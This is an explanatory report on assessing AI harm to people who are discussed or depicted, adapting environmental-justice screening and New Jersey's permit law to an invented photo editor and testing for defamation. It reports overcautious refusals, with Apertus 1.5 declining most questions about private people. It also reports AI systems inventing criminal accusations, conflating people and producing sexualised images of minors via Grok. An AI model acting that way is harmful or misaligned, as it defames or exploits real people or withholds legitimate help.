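A screening index combines exposure and vulnerability into a score that shows which groups need closer study. California launched its index, CalEnviroScreen, in 2013. *CalEnviroScreen 5.0* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which the state released in July 2026. This version combines 23 indicators, such as pesticide use per square mile and the share of residents in poverty, into one score for each census tract.

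Pounds of pesticide and poverty rates have different units, so every indicator is first converted into a percentile, the share of tracts with a lower value. The percentiles are then averaged within four components. Exposures, such as dirty air, and environmental effects, such as nearby waste sites, make up the pollution score. Environmental effects count half as much as exposures, because living near a waste site doesn't necessarily mean coming into contact with the waste. Health conditions and socioeconomic factors make up the population score. Each score is scaled so that the highest tract in the state gets 10, and the two are multiplied, for a maximum of 100.

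August and colleagues work through a tract in Parlier, a small town near Fresno:

- Pollution: (64.57 + 0.5 × 40.96) ÷ 1.5 = 56.70. The state's highest value is 82.39, so the scaled score is 56.70 ÷ 82.39 × 10 = 6.88.
- Population: (88.54 + 81.27) ÷ 2 = 84.91. The state's highest value is 96.71, so the scaled score is 84.91 ÷ 96.71 × 10 = 8.78.
- Overall: 6.88 × 8.78 = 60.41, which puts the tract in the top 5% of the state.

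Parlier has less traffic than about 85% of tracts, so an agency that looked only at traffic would pass it over. But its drinking water is among the most contaminated in the state, its pesticide use is at the 95th percentile, and its poverty rate is at the 98th.

California multiplies the two scores because vulnerability seems to amplify the effect of pollution. August and colleagues cite a study of postmenopausal women in which the link between long-term particle pollution and heart disease was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. They also note that some people, such as children, may be ten times as sensitive to certain chemicals as others, and that emergency planners already use the formula "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability". Multiplying also spreads the scores over a wider range than adding, which makes tracts easier to tell apart.

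August and colleagues write that nobody should use the index to assess the effects of a proposed action, because it describes conditions at one moment and can't predict how they will change. An agency can use it to decide where to look, but needs another method to decide whether to allow a new factory there. Releasing the photo editor is also a proposed action, so a high score can't settle whether to launch it.

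### Scoring the photo editor

A team can do the same arithmetic for groups of people instead of tracts. Here exposure means how easily and how often users could use the editor against members of the group, and vulnerability means how badly this would hurt them and how little they could do about it. The values below are invented.

| Group | Exposure (0–10) | Vulnerability (0–10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
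| Teenagers with photographs online | 7 | 9 | 63 |
| Elected politicians | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| Adults with few photographs online | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Politicians are the most exposed because anyone can find a press photograph of them, but they have staff and lawyers who can respond to a fake. Teenagers are slightly less exposed but far more vulnerable, so they rank first.

The politicians' vulnerability score of 4 assumes a press office, which a town councillor doesn't have. If the team scores the row with councillors in mind and raises vulnerability to 7, politicians reach 9 × 7 = 63 and tie with teenagers for first place. A reasonable disagreement about whom the row describes can therefore change the ranking. The formula also gives a very exposed, fairly vulnerable adult the same score as a fairly exposed, very vulnerable child. Many people would reject that equivalence, but the formula can't reflect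 their objection unless the team gives some groups extra moral weight.

Multiplying also treats the scores as true quantities, so that 8 means twice as much as 4, although a team choosing values in a meeting has only a rough order in mind. Suppose another group scores 6 × 6 = 36, the same as the politicians' original 9 × 4. If the team had used a scale that started one point lower, the scores would be 5 × 5 = 25 and 8 × 3 = 24, and the new group would rank above the politicians instead of tying with them. CalEnviroScreen has a similar problem. August and colleagues warn that a tract at the 30th percentile isn't necessarily three times as affected as one at the 10th, yet the formula multiplies scores built from those percentiles.

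A pollution score of zero also makes the whole score zero, however vulnerable the group. This is right if no pollution reaches the group, but wrong if nobody measured it. CalEnviroScreen therefore gives a tract a zero when it has no hazardous waste facilities, but leaves an indicator out of the average when the data are missing. A lab that has received no complaints from a group should treat this as missing data, since most non-users don't know where to complain.

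The formula also assumes that exposure and vulnerability are independent. Smoke reaches people whether or not they have weak lungs, but someone who wants to humiliate a classmate may well choose one who can't fight back. In malicious use, vulnerability raises exposure, so a team that scores the two separately will probably underestimate the exposure of the most vulnerable people.

CalEnviroScreen doesn't need to correct for population because its tracts are roughly equal in size, but the editor's groups vary. Suppose 5% of the four million pictures of other people that the editor will handle each month show teenagers, and one in 1,000 of those edits is abusive. That makes 200 victims if each abusive edit harms a different person. If 60% show adults with few photographs online, and one in 10,000 of those edits is abusive, there are 240 victims. The group with the lowest score would then have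 more victims than the group with the highest, so the team should record both the risk to each person and the expected number of victims.

### When the number stands in for the harm

A more serious flaw in the low score for adults with few photographs online is that the exposure value of 2 measures how many pictures of them strangers can find, although a former partner needs only one. For an adult whose former partner is hostile, exposure might be 6 and vulnerability 9, for a score of 54. The row's average hides the higher score for these people, just as a tract's score can hide one badly polluted street.

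In a comparative history of impact assessment that Rakova and Dobbe quote, Metcalf and colleagues argue that the "impacts" in an algorithmic impact assessment are constructs that act as proxies for harms and often differ from them. Photographs online, complaints received and prompts blocked are impacts in this sense, while the harms include losing a custody case or being afraid to go to school.

A lab needs such proxies because it can count blocked prompts every day but will rarely learn about the custody case. However, the team may start to manage the proxy instead of the harm. It could improve its nudity filter until flagged images fall by 90%, and report success, while users keep making humiliating pictures that contain no nudity. Next to each number, the team should write down the harm it stands for and one way the number could fail to track that harm. A sentence about former partners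 would have revealed the mistake in the adults' exposure score.

### How far the ranking depends on the modeller

Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, tested how much CalEnviroScreen's results depend on choices about which reasonable people could disagree. These choices matter because California labels roughly the top quarter of tracts "disadvantaged communities" and earmarks money for them. The researchers estimated that the label increased a tract's funding by 104%, or $2.08 billion over four years across 2,007 tracts.

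They rebuilt version 4.0 of the index, varying the health measures and how indicators were scaled and combined. Small changes like these could alter the designation of 16.1% of all tracts, when only 25% are designated. Replacing percentiles with z-scores, which preserve how far each value lies from the average, changed 5.3% of designated tracts. A tract at the 75th percentile, the cut-off, could move by 44 percentile ranks, while one at the 95th could move by 18. The index is therefore much better at finding the worst-affected places than at deciding which tracts fall just above or below the cut-off.

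Some of these choices favour one group over another. The index measured respiratory health by emergency room visits for asthma, which underrepresent people who rarely use emergency rooms. When Huynh and colleagues used survey data on chronic lung disease instead, more tracts with large foreign-born populations qualified. But adding measures such as cancer and kidney disease disqualified some tracts with large Black populations, because it reduced the influence of low birth weight, which affects Black infants disproportionately. Someone manipulating the index could also make it favour one political party up to 39% more.

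August and colleagues accept that the tool is sensitive to such changes but reply that its methods are simple, public and open to comment. That is a fair defence, since Huynh and colleagues could audit the index only because California publishes everything. A lab's internal score would have the same weaknesses, but outsiders could not find them.

Huynh and colleagues suggest a remedy that is easy to copy, which is to combine the results of more than one model. California had decided to honour designations from both the current and the previous version of the index, which reduced its sensitivity by 40.7%. Adding a third model brought the reduction to 71.0%. The photo-editing team could likewise rank its groups in three ways, by the product of the two scores, by the higher of the two, and by the expected number of victims, then look closely at any group near the top of any ranking. With only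 six rows, this will probably include all of them. An index is more useful when the list has dozens of rows, although scoring even a short list makes the team state its reasons.

August and colleagues chose percentiles partly so that tracts with many fairly high indicators would outrank those with a few extreme ones. This suits accumulated pollution better than abuse, since a teenager in a fake sexual image may have only one, extreme problem. The ranking by the higher score also guards against placing such a case too low.

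### Adding a new burden to the old ones

Regulators usually assess one pollutant or one source at a time. Suppose a neighbourhood has five workshops that each emit a quarter of the amount that would make people ill. A sixth such workshop would pass if assessed alone, although the residents already breathe more than the harmful amount. Cumulative impact assessment corrects for this by adding up the burden on one group from many sources, including pollution, poverty and poor health. California's environmental agency has used a similar definition since 2005.

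Burdens are likely to accumulate in the same communities. The University of Michigan's *How new tools are helping officials, communities work toward environmental justice* describes a study by Paul Mohai and Charles Lee, who used EJScreen data. They found that several burdens were most likely to occur together in communities of colour and in places where residents had limited English.

In a cumulative assessment for a proposed project, the assessor identifies the people affected, measures what they already bear, estimates what the project would add, and compares the total with the burden on others. Measuring and estimating are the hardest steps because the burdens have no common unit and may reinforce one another. August and colleagues note that in recent guidance, the EPA and the National Academies (the US advisory bodies on science) ask assessors to fit the method to the stressors and the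 decision, and don't prescribe a single formula.

The EPA published a framework for using such assessments in November 2024 and asked for comments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unfinished Business* (2026) reports that the agency had not responded to any of the comments as of September 2026, and that changes since January 2025 have undermined its ability to use the framework.

### New Jersey's power to refuse

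New Jersey was the first state to make a polluter's permit depend on the existing burden on a community. Its law, *An Act concerning the disproportionate environmental and public health impacts of pollution* (2020), covers eight kinds of facility, including landfills, incinerators and major sources of air pollution. It applies in any "overburdened community", defined as a census block group where at least 35% of households have low incomes, at least 40% of residents identify as minority or as members of a state-recognised tribe, or at least 40% of households have limited English. No score is involved, so a company can look up in advance whether its site qualifies.

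An applicant must write an environmental justice impact statement covering the stressors the facility would add, those it can't avoid, and those the community already bears. At least 60 days later, the applicant must hold a public hearing in the community, announced in at least two local newspapers. The state's Department of Environmental Protection must then wait at least 45 days before deciding.

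The department must refuse a permit for a new facility that would cause or contribute to a higher cumulative burden on its community than other communities bear, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest in that community. In that case the department may grant a permit with conditions. When an existing facility applies to expand or to renew its air permit, the department can attach conditions but can't refuse.

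The exception is narrow. In January 2026 a state appeals court upheld the department's rules, and ESG Dive quotes the court's finding that neither the department nor applicants may trade weaker pollution cuts for more jobs and tax revenue. The rules also require some applicants to adopt the most effective pollution control available, and those applicants can't reject it because of its cost.

In its first decision under the law, in June 2025, the department let a recycling centre in Linden expand on condition that the centre discourage engine idling, evaluate its vehicle fleet and carry out a community engagement plan (NJDEP, *Environmental Justice Newsletter*, 2025). These conditions are modest, and the law would not have allowed the department to refuse the expansion.

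The New Jersey Supreme Court has since agreed to review parts of the rules, which stay in force in the meantime. Antzoulis (2026), in *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*, explains two disputes that a lab with a similar policy would soon face. In the first, the scrap industry objects to the department treating a plant that has run for decades without a required approval as new, which exposes it to refusal. The second concerns the department's online map of 26 stressors. The department calls the map guidance, but a group representing employers and union engineers argues that it effectively decides which facilities the law covers and so should have gone through formal rulemaking. People can easily come to treat a screening tool's results as decisions, even when its makers say they shouldn't.

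### An environmental justice audit for algorithms

Rakova and Dobbe have gone furthest in bringing these ideas to AI. They argue that an algorithm can't be separated from the society and natural environment it operates in, so an audit that examines only data and code will miss much of the harm. They divide the connections into social-ecological (between people and nature), ecological-technological (between nature and machines) and social-technological (between people and machines).

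Their framework is a grid of questions for auditors. The columns are the three kinds of connection, and the rows are three themes from environmental justice research: the practical and material side of everyday life; community, identity and attachment to places; and the relations between humans and the rest of nature. The questions include whether the system affects people's access to water, food and energy, and how the material effects of computing infrastructure vary across communities.

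Most of the grid concerns minerals, electricity, water and land. These questions suit people who live near a data centre, for whom a tool like CalEnviroScreen works without adaptation. For people whom a system discusses, impersonates or targets, the useful cell is where community and identity meet the social-technological column. Its questions cover what counts as data in the audit, whose knowledge the auditors take into account, how the system affects the identity of intended and unintended users, and how much power the communities have to shape the audit. The photo-editing team could use the question about knowledge straight away. If its evidence consists of filter logs and support tickets, the team has no information from the people in the pictures.

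Rakova and Dobbe also recommend that auditors consider more perspectives and scenarios, and that they report uncertainties and rejected options along with the verdict. They call for meaningful access to redress, so that people can report harms, contest them and seek correction. And they recommend studying impact in particular places and through the relationships between people there, preferably with tools that local communities develop themselves.

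The framework has no scores, thresholds or decision rule, so a team that answered every question would understand its system better but still wouldn't know whether to release it. Rakova and Dobbe present the framework as a starting point that future work must connect to existing policy and practice. The advice on relationships is the most valuable part for conversational AI, because the people who abuse a photo editor often know their victims.

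### What carries over without a map

Because pollution has a location, an agency can draw a circle around a chimney, look up who lives inside it and invite them to a meeting. The residents can also find one another without the agency's help. People in edited photographs are scattered across the world, and usually neither the lab nor the other victims know who they are. Harm from AI systems can still be concentrated in particular groups. Fakes of teenagers tend to cluster in schools, and false answers can cluster in a language for which the model has little training text. The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) defines a community as people who share common experiences and interactions, which would include a school year group or the speakers of a language.

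Inspectors can also measure a pollutant such as lead in micrograms, and more lead generally does more harm. Fake images have no comparable unit, since a single picture sent to one employer may do more damage than a thousand copies of another. A polluter also needs a permit from an authority that gains nothing from the factory, whereas an AI lab mostly decides on its own releases, except where the law restricts them.

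*The screening index* is still useful for deciding whom to study first. Its separation of exposure from vulnerability is worth keeping because it stops a team from ranking people by fame alone. To measure exposure, the lab needs to know how many uploads show people in each group and what users ask the editor to do to them. However, estimating the ages of people in users' pictures means analysing non-users who never agreed to it. To limit this, the lab could sample a few thousand pictures a month, keep only the totals and delete the rest. For vulnerability, it needs outside evidence, such as helpline case records with names removed, or surveys of people who have found fake pictures of themselves.

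The affected groups should help choose the indicators. California worked with community organisations on CalEnviroScreen 5.0 before publishing a draft, and August and colleagues report that new indicators for diabetes and small sources of toxic air pollution resulted from this work and later public comments. A domestic-abuse organisation would probably have told the photo-editing team that the number of pictures online is a poor measure of exposure.

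*Cumulative impact assessment* applies to conversational AI in a reduced form, as a question about what harm people already suffer from other tools. In a cumulative assessment, existing harm counts against adding more. This challenges the common defence that a system can be released because similar ones are already available. The developers of Apertus 1.5 relied on a comparison of this kind.

Both arguments can be right, depending on whether a new tool adds victims or only replaces the tool an abuser would have used anyway. A sixth workshop adds smoke to the air whatever the other five do, but a determined abuser who already has a face-swapping program may make the same picture with either tool, so the new editor changes little. However, an assistant with 10 million users makes this ability available to pupils who would never have looked for a specialised program, and some of them will act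 on impulse. A popular, easy editor is therefore likely to add many victims, and a lab that claims otherwise should have to provide evidence.

For that, the lab needs a baseline. It could pay for an anonymous survey in which pupils report, before launch and again some months later, whether anyone has made a fake picture of them. If it launches in one region first, it can use a second region to estimate what would have happened without the editor. Reports to helplines and social media platforms would also help, particularly if they record which tool the abuser used. No single lab can measure the whole burden on teenagers, but three or four would get much closer by sharing their counts.

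The New Jersey law carries over least well as a legal instrument, because no agency issues permits for photo editors and the lab both applies for approval and grants it. Rakova and Dobbe cite a survey in which 189 people who carry out algorithmic audits, or work closely with them, named a lack of buy-in and of power to enforce the results as their biggest problems. An internal rule won't fix either problem unless the person who applies it is independent of the product team and can stop the launch.

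The structure of New Jersey's law is still the most useful thing a lab can take from environmental justice, because it turns an assessment into a decision. The lab would write the rule before it knows the results. For example, it could decide not to offer a feature to the general public if the evidence suggests that the feature would add to the harm of a group that already suffers more than others, unless there is a compelling public interest. The rule could state that revenue and market share don't count as one. Simple triggers like those in the law would also work better here than a score. Any feature that can alter a picture of a child would get a full assessment, whatever its score.

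The rule would need to define "new", since a product team will be tempted to describe a photo editor as an expansion of an existing assistant. New Jersey's distinction protects companies that have already built a plant, but a lab can switch off a feature far more cheaply than a company can close a landfill. The lab could treat every feature that gives the system another way to affect non-users as new, and keep the power to withdraw it after launch. The lab would need the baseline from the cumulative assessment and a written comparison between groups, and it would have to publish its impact statement early enough for outsiders to respond. New Jersey gives them 60 days before the hearing. Labs that release something every few weeks will find this process slow, so they will probably have to reserve it for features that meet a trigger.

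## Testing for harm to people who are discussed

Any conversational assistant can make false statements about people or reveal private information about them from the day it is released, without a photograph or special tools. A lab can test for this before launch using only names and questions, although it needs far more of them than most teams expect.

### How a model comes to make such statements

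Staufer (2025) explains in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that the model behind an assistant encodes statistical associations rather than looking people up in a register. These associations include links between a person, a property and a value, such as a name, "occupation" and "dentist". Thousands of web pages strengthen these links for a famous person. Someone who appears on three pages leaves almost no trace, so the model may invent their traits.

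Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian private citizen, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint the privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed for him, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and received 21 years in prison. Nobody has accused Holmen of a crime. But ChatGPT gave the correct home town and number of sons, and the age gap it gave between two of the boys was close to the real one. The accurate details make the false accusation more dangerous, because a neighbour who checks the parts they know will find them correct.

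A model can also attach one person's record to somebody else's name. Wang and Musser's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* mentions a search engine built on GPT-4 that confused a professor with a convicted terrorist who had a similar name. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges that Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, confused him with a man of the same surname and called him a convicted sex offender. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that MacIsaac learned of it after a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts. Web search doesn't rule out this error, because a search can return pages about both people.

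A model can also work out private facts that nobody has written down. Someone's forum posts might mention a tram line, the year they left school and a clinic's waiting room, which together suggest a city, an age and an illness. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that models can infer location, age, income and sex from text, and that some can do so from images. An agent with web access could also collect the posts itself. A correct inference can do as much damage as a false statement, for example if an employer learns that an applicant is pregnant.

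An assistant may also get information about people from other users. It may remember what a user said about a colleague, or have access to the colleague's emails in a connected folder, and repeat the information in a message to somebody else.

### What researchers have measured

*FactNet* (2026) tested models in three tiers of languages on 2,000 facts from a large knowledge graph, divided equally among dates, relations, quantities and places. When GPT-4o didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. On English questions about relations, which cover people and organisations, it answered 65.8% correctly and 31.7% wrongly, and declined 2.5%. Across all kinds of facts, its error rate rose from 22.4% in the first tier of languages to 44.1% in the third, but its refusal rate rose only from 2.1% to 3.5%.

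GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. The figures also count every wrong answer, though most errors about people, such as an incorrect employer, do little damage. But the test leaves out people like Holmen, because everyone in a knowledge graph is documented somewhere.

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents a tool for checking what models associate with ordinary people. The researchers audited eight models, five of which they could reach only through the companies' interfaces, and ran three studies with EU residents. According to PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think*, the tool tests 50 properties with sentences such as "Harry Potter's residence is Hogwarts", using several phrasings and 20 false alternatives per property. If the model consistently favors one value, it associates that value with the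 name. The people concerned can say whether the value is right, which solves the problem of checking facts about private people. However, a correct value doesn't prove that the model has information about the person, because a Norwegian name alone is a good clue that someone speaks Norwegian. A lab should compare each result with what the model predicts for invented names of the same kind.

Tests of inference give the model a text and ask it to guess something about the writer. In an early study, Staab and colleagues (2023) found that large models could predict traits such as location, gender or income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. Later tests refine the scoring. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) uses synthetic texts and records whether the right answer is the model's first guess or among its top three, with half marks for a less precise answer. Synthetic texts put nobody's privacy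 at risk, but their clues may be easier to find than those in real posts. *Beyond PII* notes a shortage of real-world data for such research.

*InferPriv* (2026) is closer to daily use. It tests whether a message that an assistant sends on someone's behalf reveals private facts. A second model sees only the message and makes at most three guesses. It must name the underlying attribute, so "needs a lift" doesn't count, and it must distinguish the writer from relatives and other people. A lab concerned with non-users should rerun the test and score the guesses about the writer's relatives.

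### A test for false statements

A lab needs several groups of names, because each group reveals a different kind of failure.

| Names to sample | How the lab knows the truth | What failures would mainly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures, from very famous to barely known | Public records | Invented or exaggerated scandals |
| Private people who consent | The people themselves | Invention from thin data |
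| Consenting people who share a name with someone notorious | The people themselves | Confusion between two people |
| Invented names | Any biography is false | Willingness to make things up |

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026), an audit of how models fill gaps in a text, used Wikipedia page views to find public figures. A lab could use the same data to choose people at several levels of fame. According to the audit, an invented name may also belong to a real private person, so the lab should search for each invented name before using it and should never publish the accusations that the model produces.

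The questions should include neutral ones, such as "Who is this person?" or "Should I rent a flat from them?", and leading ones, such as "What was this person convicted of?" Holmen's question was neutral. *Apertus 1.5* reports using a two-stage prompt to test whether its models would accept a nonexistent lawsuit, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Results varied widely between languages and between names, so testing a few names in one language proves little. A lab should also ask each question several times, because answers vary between runs, and should do so with web search on and off.

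Graders then decide whether an answer is false, whether a reader could tell whom it describes, and how much damage it would do if the reader believed it. A wrong birthplace scores low on damage, and a false claim that someone was convicted of child abuse scores at the top. Graders should record true but private statements separately, since they breach privacy and need a different fix.

The usual rules for grading hallucinations don't suit this purpose. *HalluScore* (2026) counts a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error but not as a hallucination. That is reasonable for a test of overconfidence, but "I'm not certain, but I believe he was convicted of fraud" can still lead to someone losing a job. A lab should therefore count such an answer as a damaging falsehood and also record the hedge. *KGHaluBench* (2026) has a two-step check worth copying, which first tests whether the answer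 fits the right entity and then tests the individual facts. If the model often describes the wrong person, it should ask the user which one they mean. If it has the right person but invents details, it should more often admit that it doesn't know.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose an assistant receives 50 million questions a day about people and produces one damaging falsehood per 10,000 questions. It would produce 5,000 a day, or about 1.8 million a year. A team that tested it with 500 questions would most likely see none.

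If none of *n* independent tests fails, a lab can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because, if the rate were 3/*n*, the chance of *n* clean tests would be (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ, or about 5%. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000, the lab needs about 30,000 clean tests. If one test fails, it needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim. A target of one in a million takes three million clean tests, and even that rate would allow 50 damaging falsehoods a day.

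Thirty thousand answers are too many for people to grade carefully, so a second model will have to screen them, and people should read everything it flags. The lab can measure how many falsehoods the second model catches by mixing in answers known to contain them. If it catches 80%, the lab needs 37,500 clean tests instead of 30,000.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but answers about the same person are correlated. Suppose the lab asks 100 questions about each of 300 people. If the correlation between answers about one person is only 0.05, the 30,000 tests carry about as much information as 30,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.05), or roughly 5,000, independent ones. The bound then rises to about one in 1,700. Asking a few questions about thousands of people is therefore better than asking many questions about a few hundred.

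A single overall rate can also hide the people most at risk, as these invented figures show.

| Group | Questions a day | Rate of damaging falsehoods | Falsehoods a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 45 million | 1 in 50,000 | 900 |
| Private people | 5 million | 1 in 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Everyone | 50 million | about 1 in 14,700 | 3,400 |

The assistant meets the overall target of one in 10,000, but its rate for private people, who are less able to answer back, is five times that. The lab should apply the target to each group separately, which means running 30,000 tests per group with no failures. It should also report the highest rate for any one person, because one person slandered 5,000 times is a different problem from 5,000 people each slandered once, and is much easier to detect and fix.

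Leading questions produce more failures than neutral ones, so the lab needs to report a separate failure rate for each. A combined rate would depend mainly on the proportion of leading questions in the test. The lab can estimate from its logs how often users ask each kind and weight the results accordingly.

### Disclaimers

Companies and the people suing them disagree over whether a warning excuses a false statement, what counts as fault, and whether an answer shown to one user counts as published. The most developed US decision is *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it described a fictitious one that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to the media law blog Inforrm, the court did so because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not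 have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he had no damages to recover.

OpenAI's argument about disclaimers is strongest on these facts, because a false statement does little harm to a person's reputation if its only reader disbelieves it. Riehl knew ChatGPT's limits, saw repeated warnings and concluded that the accusation was false before acting on it.

But most readers are less careful than Riehl. Wang and Musser point out that OpenAI relies on these warnings in court while marketing ChatGPT as reliable and accurate. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich rejected a similar defence from Google, whose AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google had argued that people can check for themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege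 for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's reasoning that the overviews use Google's own words, that they contained claims found in no source, and that treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy. The court issued a preliminary injunction backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google planned to appeal, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

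The Munich court has the better argument where the reader has other options. A landlord who half believes an accusation can choose another applicant instead of checking it. If he reads the warning, it protects him from a bad decision, but it doesn't help the person he turns away.

### Fault

Under US law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private people generally have to prove only negligence. The companies' strongest argument is that every developer knows its models sometimes invent things, so nobody could offer a chatbot if that knowledge alone amounted to negligence. In *Walters* the court found no negligence. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) quotes OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company leads the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

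OpenAI also argued that no human can monitor outputs as they appear. Wang and Musser object that accepting this argument would leave people without a remedy even when a chatbot keeps repeating an accusation the company knows is false. How the company responds to complaints therefore matters a great deal.

The activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google raises this point. He had earlier sued Meta, whose chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, but he dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). His suit against Google lists 22 false statements from August to October 2025, including accusations of rape and claims about an ex-wife who doesn't exist. He says they all came after he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department.

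On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so the decision doesn't establish that Google defamed anyone. On that basis, Adams even accepted Google's chatbot as a possible source for the claim that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about Starbuck, though the chatbot may well have made up that number. Adams distinguished *Walters*, which the Georgia court decided after both sides had gathered evidence, and left the question of Google's disclaimers for later.

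Wang and Musser describe a middle course that New York University's law clinic proposed in a brief for the *Walters* case. A court could ask whether the developer had a safer design that would have kept the product useful, and whether it properly monitored the system after release. This is a sensible standard for a lab to prepare for, since it can document its answers to both questions. Company lawyers may worry that a record of failed tests will show that the company knew of the problem, but under the clinic's standard, failing to look for problems would also count against it. In *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), two lawyers advise companies to test answers that profile or summarise people before deployment, and expect courts to treat inaction after a complaint as evidence of recklessness.

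### Publication, and Holmen's other route

A chatbot's answer to a single user can count as published under US defamation law, which defines publication as communicating a statement to anyone other than its subject. Some people disagree because the next user may get a different answer, but the law professor Eugene Volokh points out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* that the law has always covered personal letters and telephone calls. Companies have a better argument about the extent of the harm, because a person who can't see other users' conversations will struggle to show how many people read the statement or believed it. English law requires serious harm to reputation, and Inforrm expects a claimant to have difficulty proving it when only one sceptical reader saw the statement.

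Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has the evidence that Walters lacked. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state attorney general was suing it, citing sources that contained no such claim. According to the complaint, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of this, and the company estimates its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Few private individuals could gather such evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company seems not to be a public figure and appears able to prove its losses. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline, without deciding whether Google had defamed the company.

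Holmen's own chat would not count as publication under the US rule, because ChatGPT gave the answer only to him. His complaint relies instead on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors. In the complaint, noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

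There is also a dispute over whether a model contains personal data under the GDPR. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes the view of Hamburg's data protection commissioner that it does not, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations that no longer refer to anyone. Staufer treats an association as personal data if it concerns an identifiable person and someone can recover it by means reasonably likely to be used. This definition is more useful to a lab because the lab can test for such associations by prompting the model.

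### Blocking names

The quickest way to stop false statements about someone is to block their name, so that the assistant breaks off any answer containing it. ChatGPT users noticed such blocks in late 2024. One blocked name belonged to an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having been imprisoned for bribery. A block takes effect within hours and needs no retraining. Blocking a private person's rare name also affects other users very little.

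Blocking a name does much more harm when the person is powerful. A reporter comparing a minister's statements over ten years, or a voter asking about the minister's real criminal conviction, would get no answer. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for content filters, includes requests that come close to defamation but may be legitimate, such as a public disclosure of corporate misconduct, a harsh restaurant review and an exposé of a local business owner. A name block would stop any of these requests that named a blocked person. Powerful people are also the most likely to ask for a block, because they have lawyers who watch for mentions of them.

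If the lab blocks a common name because of one complaint, it also affects other people with that name. The assistant can no longer help a student who has the name write a CV, or summarise a paper by a researcher who shares it. Filters also miss some names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that language models overlook ambiguous names, and cites earlier work showing demographic bias in other name-recognition tools. Users can get around a block by asking about "the mayor of" a town instead of using the mayor's name. And a block helps only people who have found out what the assistant says about them.

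Narrower measures than blocking a person's whole name do less unintended harm. The assistant can decline to accuse anyone of a crime unless it has found a source for the accusation that is about that same person, and it can ask which person the user means when several share a name. The lab can block one false claim instead of the name. If it has to block the name for a few days while it prepares a narrower fix, it should set a date for lifting the block.

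A model that refuses every question about people would pass all 30,000 tests, so a lab should also ask questions whose true answers are damaging, such as what a convicted politician was convicted of, and count each refusal as a failure. Apertus 1.5's developers report that the vast majority of its responses to questions about private people were refusals. On a separate benchmark of prompts that mostly deserve an answer, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% over the later stages of training. Some of those prompts do merit a refusal, but the rise suggests that part of the model's caution about people may be a general reluctance to answer.

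## Testing for harm to people who are impersonated or depicted

An assistant can falsely accuse someone with only a name, but to imitate them it needs a picture, a recording or some facts about their life. Most people have put such material online. Conversational systems can use it to alter photographs, clone voices or run a persona, which is a chatbot that answers as if it were a particular person. The best-documented harm comes from altered photographs, in a case involving a photo editor much like the invented one.

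### How Grok's image editor reached the public

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. It owned the social network X when Grok's image editor came out, and has since become part of SpaceX. A user could tag Grok's X account under a stranger's photograph and ask for a change, and the account would post the altered picture publicly.

There were warnings before Grok's new editing feature launched. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that requests to undress people grew throughout December 2025. In an incident that the group dates to December 28, Grok made sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16, and its account posted an apology. The feature launched the next day, according to Gilmour's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (2026).

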